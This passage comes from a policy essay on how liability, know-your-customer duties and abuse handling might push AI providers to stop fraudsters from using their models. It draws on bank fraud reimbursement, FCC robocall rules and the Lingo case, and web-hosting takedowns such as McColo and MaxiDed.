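A card payment leaves a record that identifies the merchant's bank, but a phishing email seldom shows which model wrote it. Investigators may find out if they seize the fraudster's computer, but in most victims' cases that never happens.

The payment record also shows how much the victim lost. But when a fraudster combines several companies' models, as the dating-app studio did, nobody can say with confidence how much of the loss any one model caused, or whether a free model would have worked as well.

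Cardholders get their money back through a routine process, and the banks decide between themselves who bears the loss. A victim of AI-assisted fraud, however, has to identify the provider and sue it, and few people will do that to recover $500.

These gaps greatly reduce the share of the harm a provider can expect to pay for. Suppose investigators trace 5 per cent of the losses to a particular model, and victims sue over half of those and win 40 per cent of the cases. The provider then pays for 1 per cent of the total harm, below the 2 per cent at which it broke even on a known fraudster in the earlier example.

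### Partial liability

A law could offset the low chance of detection by raising the payment in each proven case. If investigators trace 5 per cent of the harm and the provider should bear 35 per cent overall, it would have to pay seven times the loss in each proven case. That would be hard to justify to a court, especially if the provider had been only slightly careless. It would also make a few cases very expensive and give providers a reason to avoid keeping records that might help investigators.

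A narrower rule could make a provider pay only for harm that occurs after it receives a specific and credible report. If a bank reported the fraudster's account on the first of the month and the provider took 21 days to close it, the provider would owe about $35,000. This would make slow reviews much more expensive without penalising the provider for abuse it had no realistic way to detect.

Like the EU's rule for platforms, it would do little about fraud that nobody reports. It could also cause wrongful bans, because a provider facing a $35,000 bill might close any account that drew a complaint. A competitor could exploit this with false reports. The law could reduce that danger by accepting reports only from banks, police and other bodies that would face penalties for careless accusations, and by letting the provider suspend an account briefly while it investigated.

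Britain's practice of splitting the cost would also suit AI, because several companies can usually help to prevent the same fraud. The bank that holds the mule account might pay most of the loss and recover a smaller part from an AI provider that had ignored a report. But Britain could split the cost in half because every bank transfer has one sending bank and one receiving bank, while a fraud that involves three AI models and a social network has no equally obvious division.

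### Safe harbours for reasonable care

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. For an AI provider, the standard might be verifying large customers, monitoring for known kinds of abuse and answering credible reports within a day. A provider that had done these things would not have to pay when it failed to catch a fraudster, so it would have less reason to ban every customer who looked slightly suspicious.

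The standard is difficult to set, partly because fraudsters change their methods faster than legislators rewrite rules. If the standard requires reviewers to examine flagged accounts within 24 hours, a provider can comply by giving each account 30 seconds. Once it has complied, it gains nothing by doing more, even if a new detection method would be cheap and effective.

Britain avoided this problem by making banks pay even when they had been careful. A bank that found a better way to detect mule accounts saved money immediately, without waiting for the regulator to approve the method. This kind of liability works best when losses are easy to measure and trace, and losses from AI-assisted fraud are hard to measure and trace. A safe harbour may therefore be more practical for AI providers, as long as independent auditors test whether the safeguards find abuse, not just whether they exist.

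The auditors could open test accounts that behave like those of fraudsters, much as researchers bought goods from spam sellers. If a provider caught 20 of 100 test accounts while its competitors caught 70, it would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care. The tests would also need accounts that imitate honest but unusual customers, such as security researchers. Otherwise, a provider could pass by banning too many people.

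### Insurance

Insurance could ensure that victims are paid when a provider cannot pay them itself, but it could also weaken the incentive that liability creates to prevent harm. Suppose a provider expects to pay victims $10 million a year and could halve that by spending $2 million on reviewers. Without insurance, hiring them saves it $3 million. If an insurer covers all its payments for a fixed premium, hiring them leaves it $2 million worse off.

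An insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to providers with good safeguards or by making each provider pay the first part of every claim. To do this, it has to estimate how likely abuse is at each provider. Card networks have decades of monthly dispute figures for this, but insurers have few comparable records of harm from AI, and the providers hold most of the relevant information.

In 2025 several large insurers responded by asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurance is more likely to work for common frauds, which cause many moderate losses, than for the catastrophic incident that Anthropic warned investors about. Even for common frauds, insurers would need to see enough claims to set a price.

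A provider could instead copy the reserves that banks hold against risky merchants. It might ask for a $10,000 deposit from each new customer who wants to send large volumes of messages, and return it after six months if no abuse is proven. The provider could use the deposit to compensate victims, and it would deter fraudsters who expected the provider to catch them. But it would do little to deter a fraudster who expected to take $50,000 and disappear, and an honest start-up might not have $10,000 to spare.

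## Whether a duty to know the customer works: telephone carriers and AI companies

Victims of AI-assisted fraud can rarely trace it to a provider, which limits the effect of liability. A know-your-customer rule applies earlier, when a customer opens an account. US telephone carriers have had such a duty since their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), adopted it in 2020. Carriers have much the same conflict of interest as AI providers, because the rule requires them to turn away callers who would pay them.

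### How an illegal call reaches a telephone

Suppose a fraudster wants to play a recorded message about unpaid taxes to a million Americans. The fraudster opens an account with an originating carrier, the company that puts the calls onto the telephone network. This is often a small firm that sends calls over the internet. Each call then passes through one or more intermediate carriers to the recipient's carrier.

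Carriers commonly charge by the minute, and each one pays part of what it charges to the next carrier and keeps the rest. If 150,000 people answer and listen for an average of 20 seconds, the calls last 50,000 minutes. An originating carrier that charges 1 cent a minute and pays 0.7 cents to the next carrier keeps $150. If one in 10,000 of the people who answer loses $500, the victims lose $7,500, which is 50 times what the carrier keeps.

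The recipient's carrier has more reason than the originating carrier to stop the calls, because they annoy its own customers, but it knows little about who is calling. The originating carrier knows the most about the caller but bears almost none of the harm. An AI provider is in the same position as the originating carrier when a customer uses its model to write phishing emails.

In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, the FCC says the prospect of revenue growth deters some carriers from making even basic checks on the companies that send them calls. Numeracle, which sells identity services for callers, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would gain if carriers had to hand their checks to outside firms, but its description of how carriers earn money is accurate.

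### Call signing

Fraudsters often spoof calls, making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. To make this harder, the FCC requires carriers to use the STIR/SHAKEN system. The originating carrier attaches a digital signature that identifies the carrier and the caller's number and gives the call one of three grades. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The system works only on internet-based networks, so calls that cross older equipment can lose their signatures.

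| Grade | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether they may use the number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network |

Even a correct A grade does not show that the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents 1,000 telephone numbers is entitled to display them. The credit bureau TransUnion gave the FCC figures showing that 89.4 per cent of calls from the ten carriers considered the biggest sources of robocalls (automated calls) had an A. Some of those carriers may have given undeserved grades, while others may have graded honestly and still carried a lot of fraud.

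### Tracing calls and checking other carriers

The signature also helps investigators find out where a call came from. In a "traceback", an industry group asks the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

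Since 2021 the FCC has also kept a public register called the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which carriers describe how they prevent illegal calls. A carrier may accept calls directly only from companies on the register, so removal cuts a company off from the US network. The register had more than 11,000 entries in July 2026 and covers resellers that own no network, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

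An originating carrier must know who its customers are and take other "affirmative, effective measures" to stop them from making illegal calls. The FCC lets the carrier choose the measures. Every carrier must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies that send it calls directly are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic.

Checking upstream companies is a much smaller job than checking callers. The United States has about 471 million retail telephone connections, but the register listed only 10,872 companies in April 2026. Most illegal calls may also come from a few of those companies. ZipDX, a conference-call company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed. That sample may not be typical of the whole country, but if it is roughly so, other carriers could stop most illegal calls by refusing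 business from a few dozen companies.

Carriers have not always acted on evidence of abuse. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, described how carriers learned from repeated tracebacks that SK Teleco was a source of scam calls but kept accepting its traffic.

### The calls that imitated President Biden

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned it. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic campaigner who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the originating carrier, gave the calls an A-level attestation, the highest rating, which certified that the caller was entitled to use that number.

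The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to carry out a list of checks on its customers, which the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) sets out. Lingo must obtain records of a business customer's legal name, place of formation, address and telephone number. It must also ask what the customer sells and look for a website, shop or other sign that it is a real business.

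These checks might not have stopped the calls. Lingo's customer was Life Corporation, an established Texas company that made automated calls for clients, including Kramer. Life Corporation could probably have supplied every document on the list. Lingo could have caught the problem more easily by checking whether Life Corporation had the right to use the number.

The settlement was far larger than Lingo's gain, since a carrier charging 1 cent a minute would earn less than $100 from 10,000 short calls. But investigators had an unusually strong reason to trace calls that imitated a president during an election. A carrier that handles fake messages about parcel deliveries might reasonably expect much less attention.

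### Uncollected fines

Many robocall fines have never been paid. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in such fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. If a company does not pay, the FCC has to ask the Department of Justice to sue for the money. Some companies are abroad, and others have few assets or have closed by the time the case ends.

The FCC did better in July 2022, when it ordered other carriers to block traffic from eight small ones that it linked to a huge robocall campaign selling car warranties. It later reported that calls about car warranties had fallen by 99 per cent. In 2023, long after the calls had fallen, it fined the people and companies behind the campaign almost $300 million. The callers may have moved on to other scams, so total robocalls may have fallen by much less.

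In April 2026, the FCC proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail to know their customers. The penalty would rise with the scale of the abuse, which Meta's expected fines for scam ads did not clearly do. However, a million calls would bring a $2.5 billion penalty, and a small carrier would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

### Removing carriers from the register

Removal is a more credible threat, because it stops a carrier's business and the FCC does not have to collect any money. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries in the register, according to NTD's *FCC Disconnects 1,200 Voice Service Providers in Robocall Crackdown* (2025). The FCC (2025) announced that it removed 185 companies in early August 2025 and more than 1,200 others on 25 August. Carriers had two business days to stop accepting calls from the removed companies,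 which need the approval of two FCC bureaus to return to the register.

The FCC removed them for failing to keep their entries accurate, which does not show that they carried illegal calls. Some may have been honest firms that neglected their paperwork, and others may have gone out of business. Firms that are careless with paperwork may also be careless about checking customers, but the number of removals is a poor measure of how much abuse the FCC stopped.

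The register soon grew again. The August removals took out about 13.7 per cent of the entries, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). That implies about 10,000 entries before the removals and fewer than 9,000 afterwards. By July 2026 there were more than 11,000. Some of the growth may have come from removed companies that corrected their entries, or from resellers of mobile service, which the FCC reminded in February 2026 that they had to register too. The figures don't show whether removed companies came back under new names, but the FCC was worried enough about returning offenders to propose new measures against them in July.

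In November 2026 the FCC blocked eight more companies for ignoring several traceback requests, Telecompaper reported. Ignoring these requests is better evidence of misconduct than an inaccurate form, since a company that refuses to say where its calls come from may be protecting a customer.

### The rules and proposals of 2026

Carriers must register and outline how they avoid carrying illegal calls, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's account of new rules for the register. The rules, which took effect in 2026, also require carriers to confirm their entries every year and set a base fine of $10,000 for false information.

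The FCC has also tried to keep telephone numbers away from fraudsters. In February it published rules on how internet telephone companies obtain US numbers directly, which took effect on 19 March (FCC, 2026). It adopted more rules in November, requiring these companies to make new certifications related to national security, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reports that the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US numbers directly.

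The FCC's three proposals, from April, May and July, would go further. Under the ideas it raised in April, carriers would collect every customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second telephone number. A customer who wanted to make a high volume of calls would also have to say what the calls were for. Carriers would look for warning signs, such as a virtual office, a newly created website or payment in cryptocurrency, and keep the records for four years after the customer left.

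The May proposal would require carriers to identify anyone who owned 10 per cent or more of an upstream company, monitor the company's traffic, and cut the company off if it was likely to be a source of illegal calls. According to the National Law Review, this would be a significant shift from flexible expectations to far more prescriptive rules. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether a carrier obtained a document than whether it made a reasonable effort. But they also let a careless carrier collect the right documents without thinking about what they show.

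### Calls and complaints since 2021

The FTC runs the National Do Not Call Registry and counts complaints about unwanted calls. Its *DNC Data Book 2025* gives these figures for fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The totals include complaints that did not specify the type of call.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | About robocalls | About live callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 1.10 million |
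| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 0.89 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 0.73 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 0.76 million |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | 0.80 million |

The timing of the fall in complaints fits the new rules quite well. Large carriers had to sign calls from the end of June 2021, and complaints fell by 39 per cent in the following fiscal year. Complaints about robocalls also fell faster than complaints about live callers, as expected from a rule aimed mainly at automated calling.

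The FTC linked the decline in complaints to its own work, including a crackdown called Operation Stop Scam Calls. But it announced that operation in July 2023, and almost all of the decline had happened by the end of that September. Complaints rose by about a quarter in 2025 but were still 48 per cent below their 2021 level, according to the FTC.

Complaints fell sharply, but the number of calls apparently did not. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated the total at about 50 billion in both 2021 and 2022. People may have received fewer of the worst calls, or their telephones may have blocked or labelled more of them. Some may also have decided that complaining was pointless.

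After several years of signing and registration, the number of robocalls Americans received had hardly changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall Research Sees Decline for 2024, Despite October Increase* (2024) reports 43.7 billion between January and October 2024, 3.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports 44.5 billion for the same months of 2025.

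The monthly number of robocalls fell during 2025, from about 5 billion in April to just under 3.8 billion in October. The August removals may have contributed, but the fall began four months before them. Calls then rose gradually to 4.35 billion in July 2026, 15 per cent above the October low, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Even so, the total for the 12 months to June 2026 was the lowest since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

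YouMail estimates the number of calls nationwide by scaling up from calls to millions of its own users, according to Enterprise Security Tech (2026). Its totals also include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 per cent of the calls in July 2026, so a rise in reminders could hide a fall in scams.

Estimates of victims' losses vary too much to settle the question. The FCC cites losses of $850 million a year from calling scams. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, put Americans' losses from scam calls and texts combined at $2 billion.

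The rules have made it easier to find and disconnect the carriers behind illegal calls, and may also have reduced the calls that bother people most. It is hard to credit much of this to the duty to know customers, because call signing, blocking and tracebacks began at about the same time, and the FCC was still complaining in 2026 that some carriers did too little to check their customers.

### Identity checks at AI providers

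AI providers introduced identity checks largely voluntarily. Anthropic asks some Claude users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie. As of June 2026, users could see the request when they tried to use certain capabilities or during what Anthropic called routine integrity checks, according to the Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic requires the physical document and does not accept scans or digital licences.

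A company called Persona runs the check and stores the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or use them to train its models. Anthropic may still ban a user who passes the check, for example for being under 18.

The check makes a large network of false accounts expensive. If people would lend their documents and faces for $50 each, a network like the one that ran 20,000 fraudulent accounts would have to spend $1 million on verification. A fraudster who needed only one account would spend $50, which is very little compared with the $50,000 a month in the earlier example.

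Identity checks therefore work best against abuse that needs many accounts, such as copying a model or reselling it. Providers already have good financial reasons to stop these abuses. The checks do less against a fraudster with a single account whose victims are all outsiders, the case in which the conflict of interest is strongest.

OpenAI checks organisations that use its API, not their individual users. Under the system it introduced in April 2025, a representative had to show a government identity document before the organisation could use some of OpenAI's most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned customer to return immediately under another company's name.

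Providers reserve some capabilities for customers they have vetted more thoroughly. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity do more security work with its models. Such programmes can protect honest customers as well as potential victims, because a security researcher looks much less suspicious to a provider that already knows where the researcher works.

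### Customer-identity rules for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

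The Department of Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

Even if the government had adopted the proposal, it might not have covered many customers of AI providers. It concerned services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas a person who sends requests to Claude or Gemini uses software the provider has chosen.

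The users of a finished model are also harder to identify than the companies that train new ones. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power for weeks or months, so a cloud company has time to spend several hours investigating the customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checks on the use of a model must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

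Export controls can also force companies to find out who their customers are. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The owner of a data centre can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows who is renting its computers, which is difficult to find out when a customer hides behind a foreign subsidiary or a reseller.

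### Shell companies and resellers

A shell company is registered but does little or no business. It can be legal, and it gives a fraudster a real company name, a registration number and valid formation documents. Many of the records that Lingo agreed to collect would therefore be genuine.

Shell companies are fairly easy to obtain anonymously. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for *Global Shell Games*. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies. Under international standards, these firms should identify the real owner with certified documents. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more closely than firms in rich countries such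 as the United States.

If each reply gave a 48 per cent chance of avoiding a proper check, a fraudster who received four replies would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one lax firm. The true chance is probably lower, because the researchers did not form the companies, and a firm might have asked for documents later. Even so, an average level of compliance offers little protection when a fraudster can choose which firm to use.

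The study is more than a decade old, but a fraudster can still form a US company without telling the government who owns it. A 2021 law required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury Department, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

The FCC's May proposal would require carriers to ask who is behind an upstream company, and an AI provider could similarly insist on meeting a customer's owner. But a fraudster could pay somebody with a clean record to pose as the owner. The provider might still notice that a two-week-old consultancy with no website wanted to send a million requests a day. Information about a customer is therefore more useful when the provider compares it with what the customer does.

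Resellers cause a different problem, because checking a reseller does not identify its users. An AI provider could adapt the carriers' duty to know upstream companies by requiring each reseller to verify its users and send a safety identifier for each one. The provider could ask the reseller for a user's name after finding serious abuse, and stop serving resellers whose users repeatedly committed fraud.

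This would work only if providers were willing to drop a reseller that brought in a lot of money. Carriers kept serving SK Teleco after many tracebacks had identified it, so telling a provider about a bad reseller may not be enough. The provider might need to fear a penalty for continuing to serve it.

### Privacy and exclusion

Requiring customers to prove their identity also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness, an abusive partner or a problem at work may not want the company to know their name. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring the training of a model does. Linking those requests to a passport would make a leak or a government demand for the records much more serious.

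Identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer service. Many of those users had sent the photos to prove their age. Anthropic's arrangement with Persona keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but somebody could still steal them from Persona.

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Others have a document that counts against them, such as the Russian citizens who lost access to Claude after showing their passports. An organisation that requires a physical passport or licence will also turn away people whose only valid document is on their phone.

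The FCC raised similar concerns when it requested comments on its April proposal, asking how to protect the information that carriers would collect and how to avoid delaying people who need a telephone. Prepaid service is especially difficult because people can buy SIM cards in shops with cash. Criminals use these cards in bulk to send fraudulent messages, but millions of Americans rely on cheap prepaid plans.

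### Checks that depend on capability and volume

Checks can also cost a provider more than they save it. Suppose 100,000 people sign up for a service, and 1,000 of them are abusers who would do an average of $50,000 of harm each. Checking everyone costs the provider $2 per person and stops 30 per cent of the abusers, which prevents $15 million of harm. But 5 per cent of the honest customers, or 4,950 people, give up rather than show their documents.

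If each of those customers would have earned the provider a margin of $100, it loses $495,000 when they leave and spends $200,000 on the checks. To break even, it would have to bear almost 5 per cent of the harm the checks prevent, without counting the money it would have earned from the abusers. A provider that bore less would have a financial reason to avoid checks, even though they would prevent more than 20 times as much harm as they cost it.

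Suppose the provider checks only its 5,000 heaviest users, who include 400 abusers responsible for 80 per cent of the harm. If the check is equally effective, it prevents $12 million of harm but drives away only 230 honest customers. Heavy users are more valuable, so assume a margin of $1,000 each. The provider loses $240,000, equal to 2 per cent of the harm prevented, and 95,000 people never have to show a document.

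The FCC has considered tiered checks for telephone customers, in which carriers would ask more questions of those who make many calls. An AI provider could base its tiers on both volume of use and the model's capabilities. It might let people use an ordinary chatbot with an email address, ask for a verified payment method before heavy API use, and require proof of identity and a stated purpose before advanced security or biology work.

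The volume of a customer's requests matters even when the model is not especially powerful. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that users can get more out of a weaker model by giving it tools or using more computing power for each task. A provider that required checks only for its newest model would miss customers who achieved similar results with thousands of requests to an older one. They recommend governing organisations and cloud services as well as individual models.

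Abusers would try to stay below any limit, just as dishonest merchants can divide their sales among several shops to avoid Visa's limits. If a provider required identification above 100,000 requests a day, a fraudster could open 20 accounts and send 90,000 from each. The provider could count accounts together if they share a payment card or device or send unusually similar requests, but some of those would belong to families or employees of the same company. It could ask the account holders for an explanation or proof of identity before banning them. This would take an honest family a few minutes, but the fraudster would have to find 20 people willing to lend their names.

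## Whether removed abusers go elsewhere: evidence from web hosting

A fraudster who fails one provider's identity check can try another. Some people conclude that strict enforcement is pointless because banned customers just take their business to a laxer rival. In their view, the abuse continues and only the strict provider loses revenue.

A provider that bans the fraudster in the earlier example gives up a $2,000 margin whether the fraudster moves to a rival or stops committing fraud, but the harm the ban prevents depends on which of these happens. Let *H* be the harm an abuser would have done without the ban, *q* the probability that they carry on elsewhere after it, and *r* the harm they then do as a share of *H*. The ban prevents an expected harm of *H*(1 − *qr*).

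Suppose 80 per cent of banned fraudsters carry on and do 70 per cent as much harm as before. A ban then prevents an average of $22,000 of the $50,000 in harm. Using $22,000 in the threshold model raises the right threshold for a ban from 11 to 22 per cent if nothing else changes. But honest customers can also switch to a rival, which makes wrongful bans less harmful and lowers the threshold.

Web hosts have been removing abusive customers for decades, and researchers have measured what happened after some of the removals.

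### How an abuse desk works

A host's abuse desk is the staff who deal with complaints about its customers. Suppose criminals break into a bakery's website and add a page that imitates a bank. The bakery pays the host and knows nothing about the page. A careful host would handle the case roughly like this:

1. The bank, or a security company working for it, emails the host a complaint with the page's address.
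2. The desk checks the page and works out which customer controls it.
3. It sends the bakery a notice and a deadline for removing the page.
4. If the page is still there at the deadline, the host blocks it or suspends the whole site.
5. If the customer turns out to be the criminal, or never fixes the problem, the host closes the account.

Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017) report in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* that an average-sized host can easily receive thousands of abuse reports a day. Nobody pays the host to read them. The abuse often does the host no direct harm, and the host loses a customer if it removes the abuser. In interviews, internet service providers put the cost of a single support call at €8 to €16. If a customer pays €5 a month, one call to explain the problem uses up roughly two or three months of fees.

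Ignoring complaints can also be expensive. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish blocklists of internet addresses that send spam, and many email systems refuse messages from those addresses. If a host tolerates one spammer, these systems may also refuse email from its other customers.

### Inside one host's records

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines a Dutch host with a long reputation for tolerating abuse. Dutch investigators raided the host in 2020 and copied its records, which contained 1.3 million abuse reports from nine years. The researchers could link only 2.6 per cent of the reports to a notice sent to the customer. Most of the reports concerned copyright, but even without those the share was under 10 per cent.

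The host sent notices for 19 per cent of spam reports but only 9 per cent of reports about malware, phishing and password-guessing attacks, although industry guidance treats spam as less urgent. Pressure from Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, probably explains the difference. In 2011 the company told a customer that it "didn't care" when Spamhaus listed that customer's IP addresses. It began to care when Spamhaus listed all of the company's addresses and thousands of people could not send email.

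Bijmans and colleagues found only four customers whom the host had removed for abuse. All four had launched denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic and can damage the attacker's own host. A reseller that drew more than 18,000 abuse reports kept its account. Another reseller lost all its servers after thousands of reports, but the host resumed business with it after negotiation.

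The case of one disreputable host shows which kinds of pressure worked on a company that did as little as it could, but not how often ordinary hosts respond to complaints. Notices about child sexual abuse material rose to 85 per cent of reports in 2020, when the Dutch government was pressing bad hosts to act and the company had opened a website for removal requests. Reports from individuals seldom had any effect.

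### Experiments with abuse reports

Many hosts are more willing to act. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested whether complaints help them do so, using reports of infected websites submitted to StopBadware, a non-profit group. They sent detailed notices about some sites, brief notices about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32 per cent of the sites with detailed notices were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those without a notice. Brief notices worked about as well as no notice.

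Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, ran a randomised experiment on 486 infected web addresses. They sent hosts and site owners detailed notices from an unknown individual, a university or StopBadware, and sent none for a control group. The infections came in two waves, and those in the second were harder to verify.

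| Experiment | Clean after 16 days, detailed notice | Clean after 16 days, no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore | 62% | 45% |
| Cetin and colleagues, first wave (77 addresses) | 65% to 81% | 35% |
| Cetin and colleagues, second wave (409 addresses) | 44% to 49% | 26% |

The ranges cover the three senders, whose results did not differ significantly. The second wave gives the more reliable estimate of the effect, because the first wave's control group had only 17 addresses. Cleanup rates varied widely among hosts. InMotion's 14 infected addresses were all clean by the end, while OVH had cleaned only about a fifth of its 38.

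Better information can therefore improve enforcement even when nobody pays the host more to act. But most owners of hacked websites presumably wanted the malware gone, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about customers who pay for a server to commit crimes.

The benefit of reporting abuse may also be limited to the addresses reported. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) followed more than 28,000 malicious web addresses that StopBadware had shared with 41 organisations. The reports led to immediate clean-up and made reinfection less likely, but over the long term some hosts became better at removing malware and others became worse.

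### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian host whose servers controlled several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam and attack websites. According to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009), these botnets sent more than 75 per cent of the world's spam. Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years. On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what was happening on its network.

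Google, which filtered email for businesses, measured a 70 per cent fall in spam, as it reported in Google's *2008* (2009). Martin noted that volumes began to rise again after two weeks. By late January they had grown by 156 per cent since November, according to eWeek's *Google*, and by the second half of March they were back where they started, Google (2009) found. If the 156 per cent is measured from the low point, the figures look like this:

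| Time | Spam volume (level before disconnection = 100) |
|---|---|
| Early November 2008 | 100 |
| Just after 11 November | 30 |
| Late January 2009 | about 77 |
| Second half of March 2009 | 100 |

If the recovery was steady between these dates, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of ordinary spam. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam sent less of it afterwards, so the effect reached well beyond California.

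Email users may have benefited less than the fall in spam suggests. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton confirmed the fall at a medium-sized British internet provider but asked whether most of the missing spam was easy to block. If so, it would have done recipients little harm, because filters would have caught it anyway.

McColo's customers went elsewhere, as the displacement argument predicts, but they took four months to restore the volume of spam. Disconnecting McColo would have been worthwhile if the six weeks' worth of spam it prevented would have done more harm than the loss of service did to any honest customers.

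### What MaxiDed earned from sheltering criminals

Spammers removed by a strict host can move to a "bulletproof" host, which knowingly accepts such customers and helps them stay online. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down a large one, MaxiDed, and seized more than seven years of its records. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used those records to work out how MaxiDed made money.

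MaxiDed ran a marketplace where merchants offered servers they had rented from legitimate hosts. It owned no network and took 20 per cent of each sale. Each offer stated which kinds of abuse were allowed. MaxiDed and its merchants used servers from 394 legitimate hosts, so a host that banned a spammer could end up supplying the same person again through a merchant.

Customers paid surprisingly little extra for a host that tolerated abuse. The median price of a dedicated server was $146 a month if the host allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't, although servers for the riskiest uses cost much more. An extra $51 a month might discourage someone who makes a few hundred dollars from spam, but it would hardly matter to a fraudster who takes $50,000 a month.

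Customers also paid in advance and bore the loss if the underlying host closed their server early, so they rented for shorter periods when their activities were more dangerous. Even in the category with the most early closures, the underlying hosts shut down only 23 per cent of servers before the lease ended.

MaxiDed, the laxer rival, made only a modest profit. It took in $3.4 million over the seven years and made about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices or equipment. The profit would have been about $680,000 if the owners' file-sharing business had paid its debts to MaxiDed. By 2017 MaxiDed was losing money, while the file-sharing business earned far more.

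These accounts weaken the claim that strict companies lose valuable revenue to competitors, at least when the customers are criminals looking for a cheap server. They also explain why pressure on individual hosts achieved so little. MaxiDed could replace almost any of its 394 suppliers, although 15 of them provided more than half the servers it sold for abusive uses. Noroozian and colleagues thought that raising MaxiDed's costs might work because its margins were thin.

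### Sanctions and rented cloud addresses

Governments have since used financial sanctions to raise these costs. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware group LockBit. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July. Sanctions generally forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with the target, so they can cut a host off from many suppliers at once.

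Aeza responded by moving its internet addresses to a British company called Hypercore, according to the US Treasury, which sanctioned Hypercore about four months later, in November 2025. Sanctions on named companies work slowly against people who can register a new company in a day.

Some criminal networks rent IP addresses from the largest cloud companies, whose traffic other businesses can't easily block. In May 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a Philippine company, for buying such addresses in bulk and selling them to people who ran fake investment sites. American victims had reported losing more than $200 million. Silent Push, a security company, had found that Funnull rented more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft.

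Amazon said it had suspended the accounts it knew about and had lost money on them, because Funnull obtained the service fraudulently and never paid. If so, Amazon had a financial reason to remove Funnull, yet Funnull kept finding new addresses. As with Alibaba's copying of Claude, continued abuse is weak evidence that the provider tolerated it.

### Where banned AI customers can go

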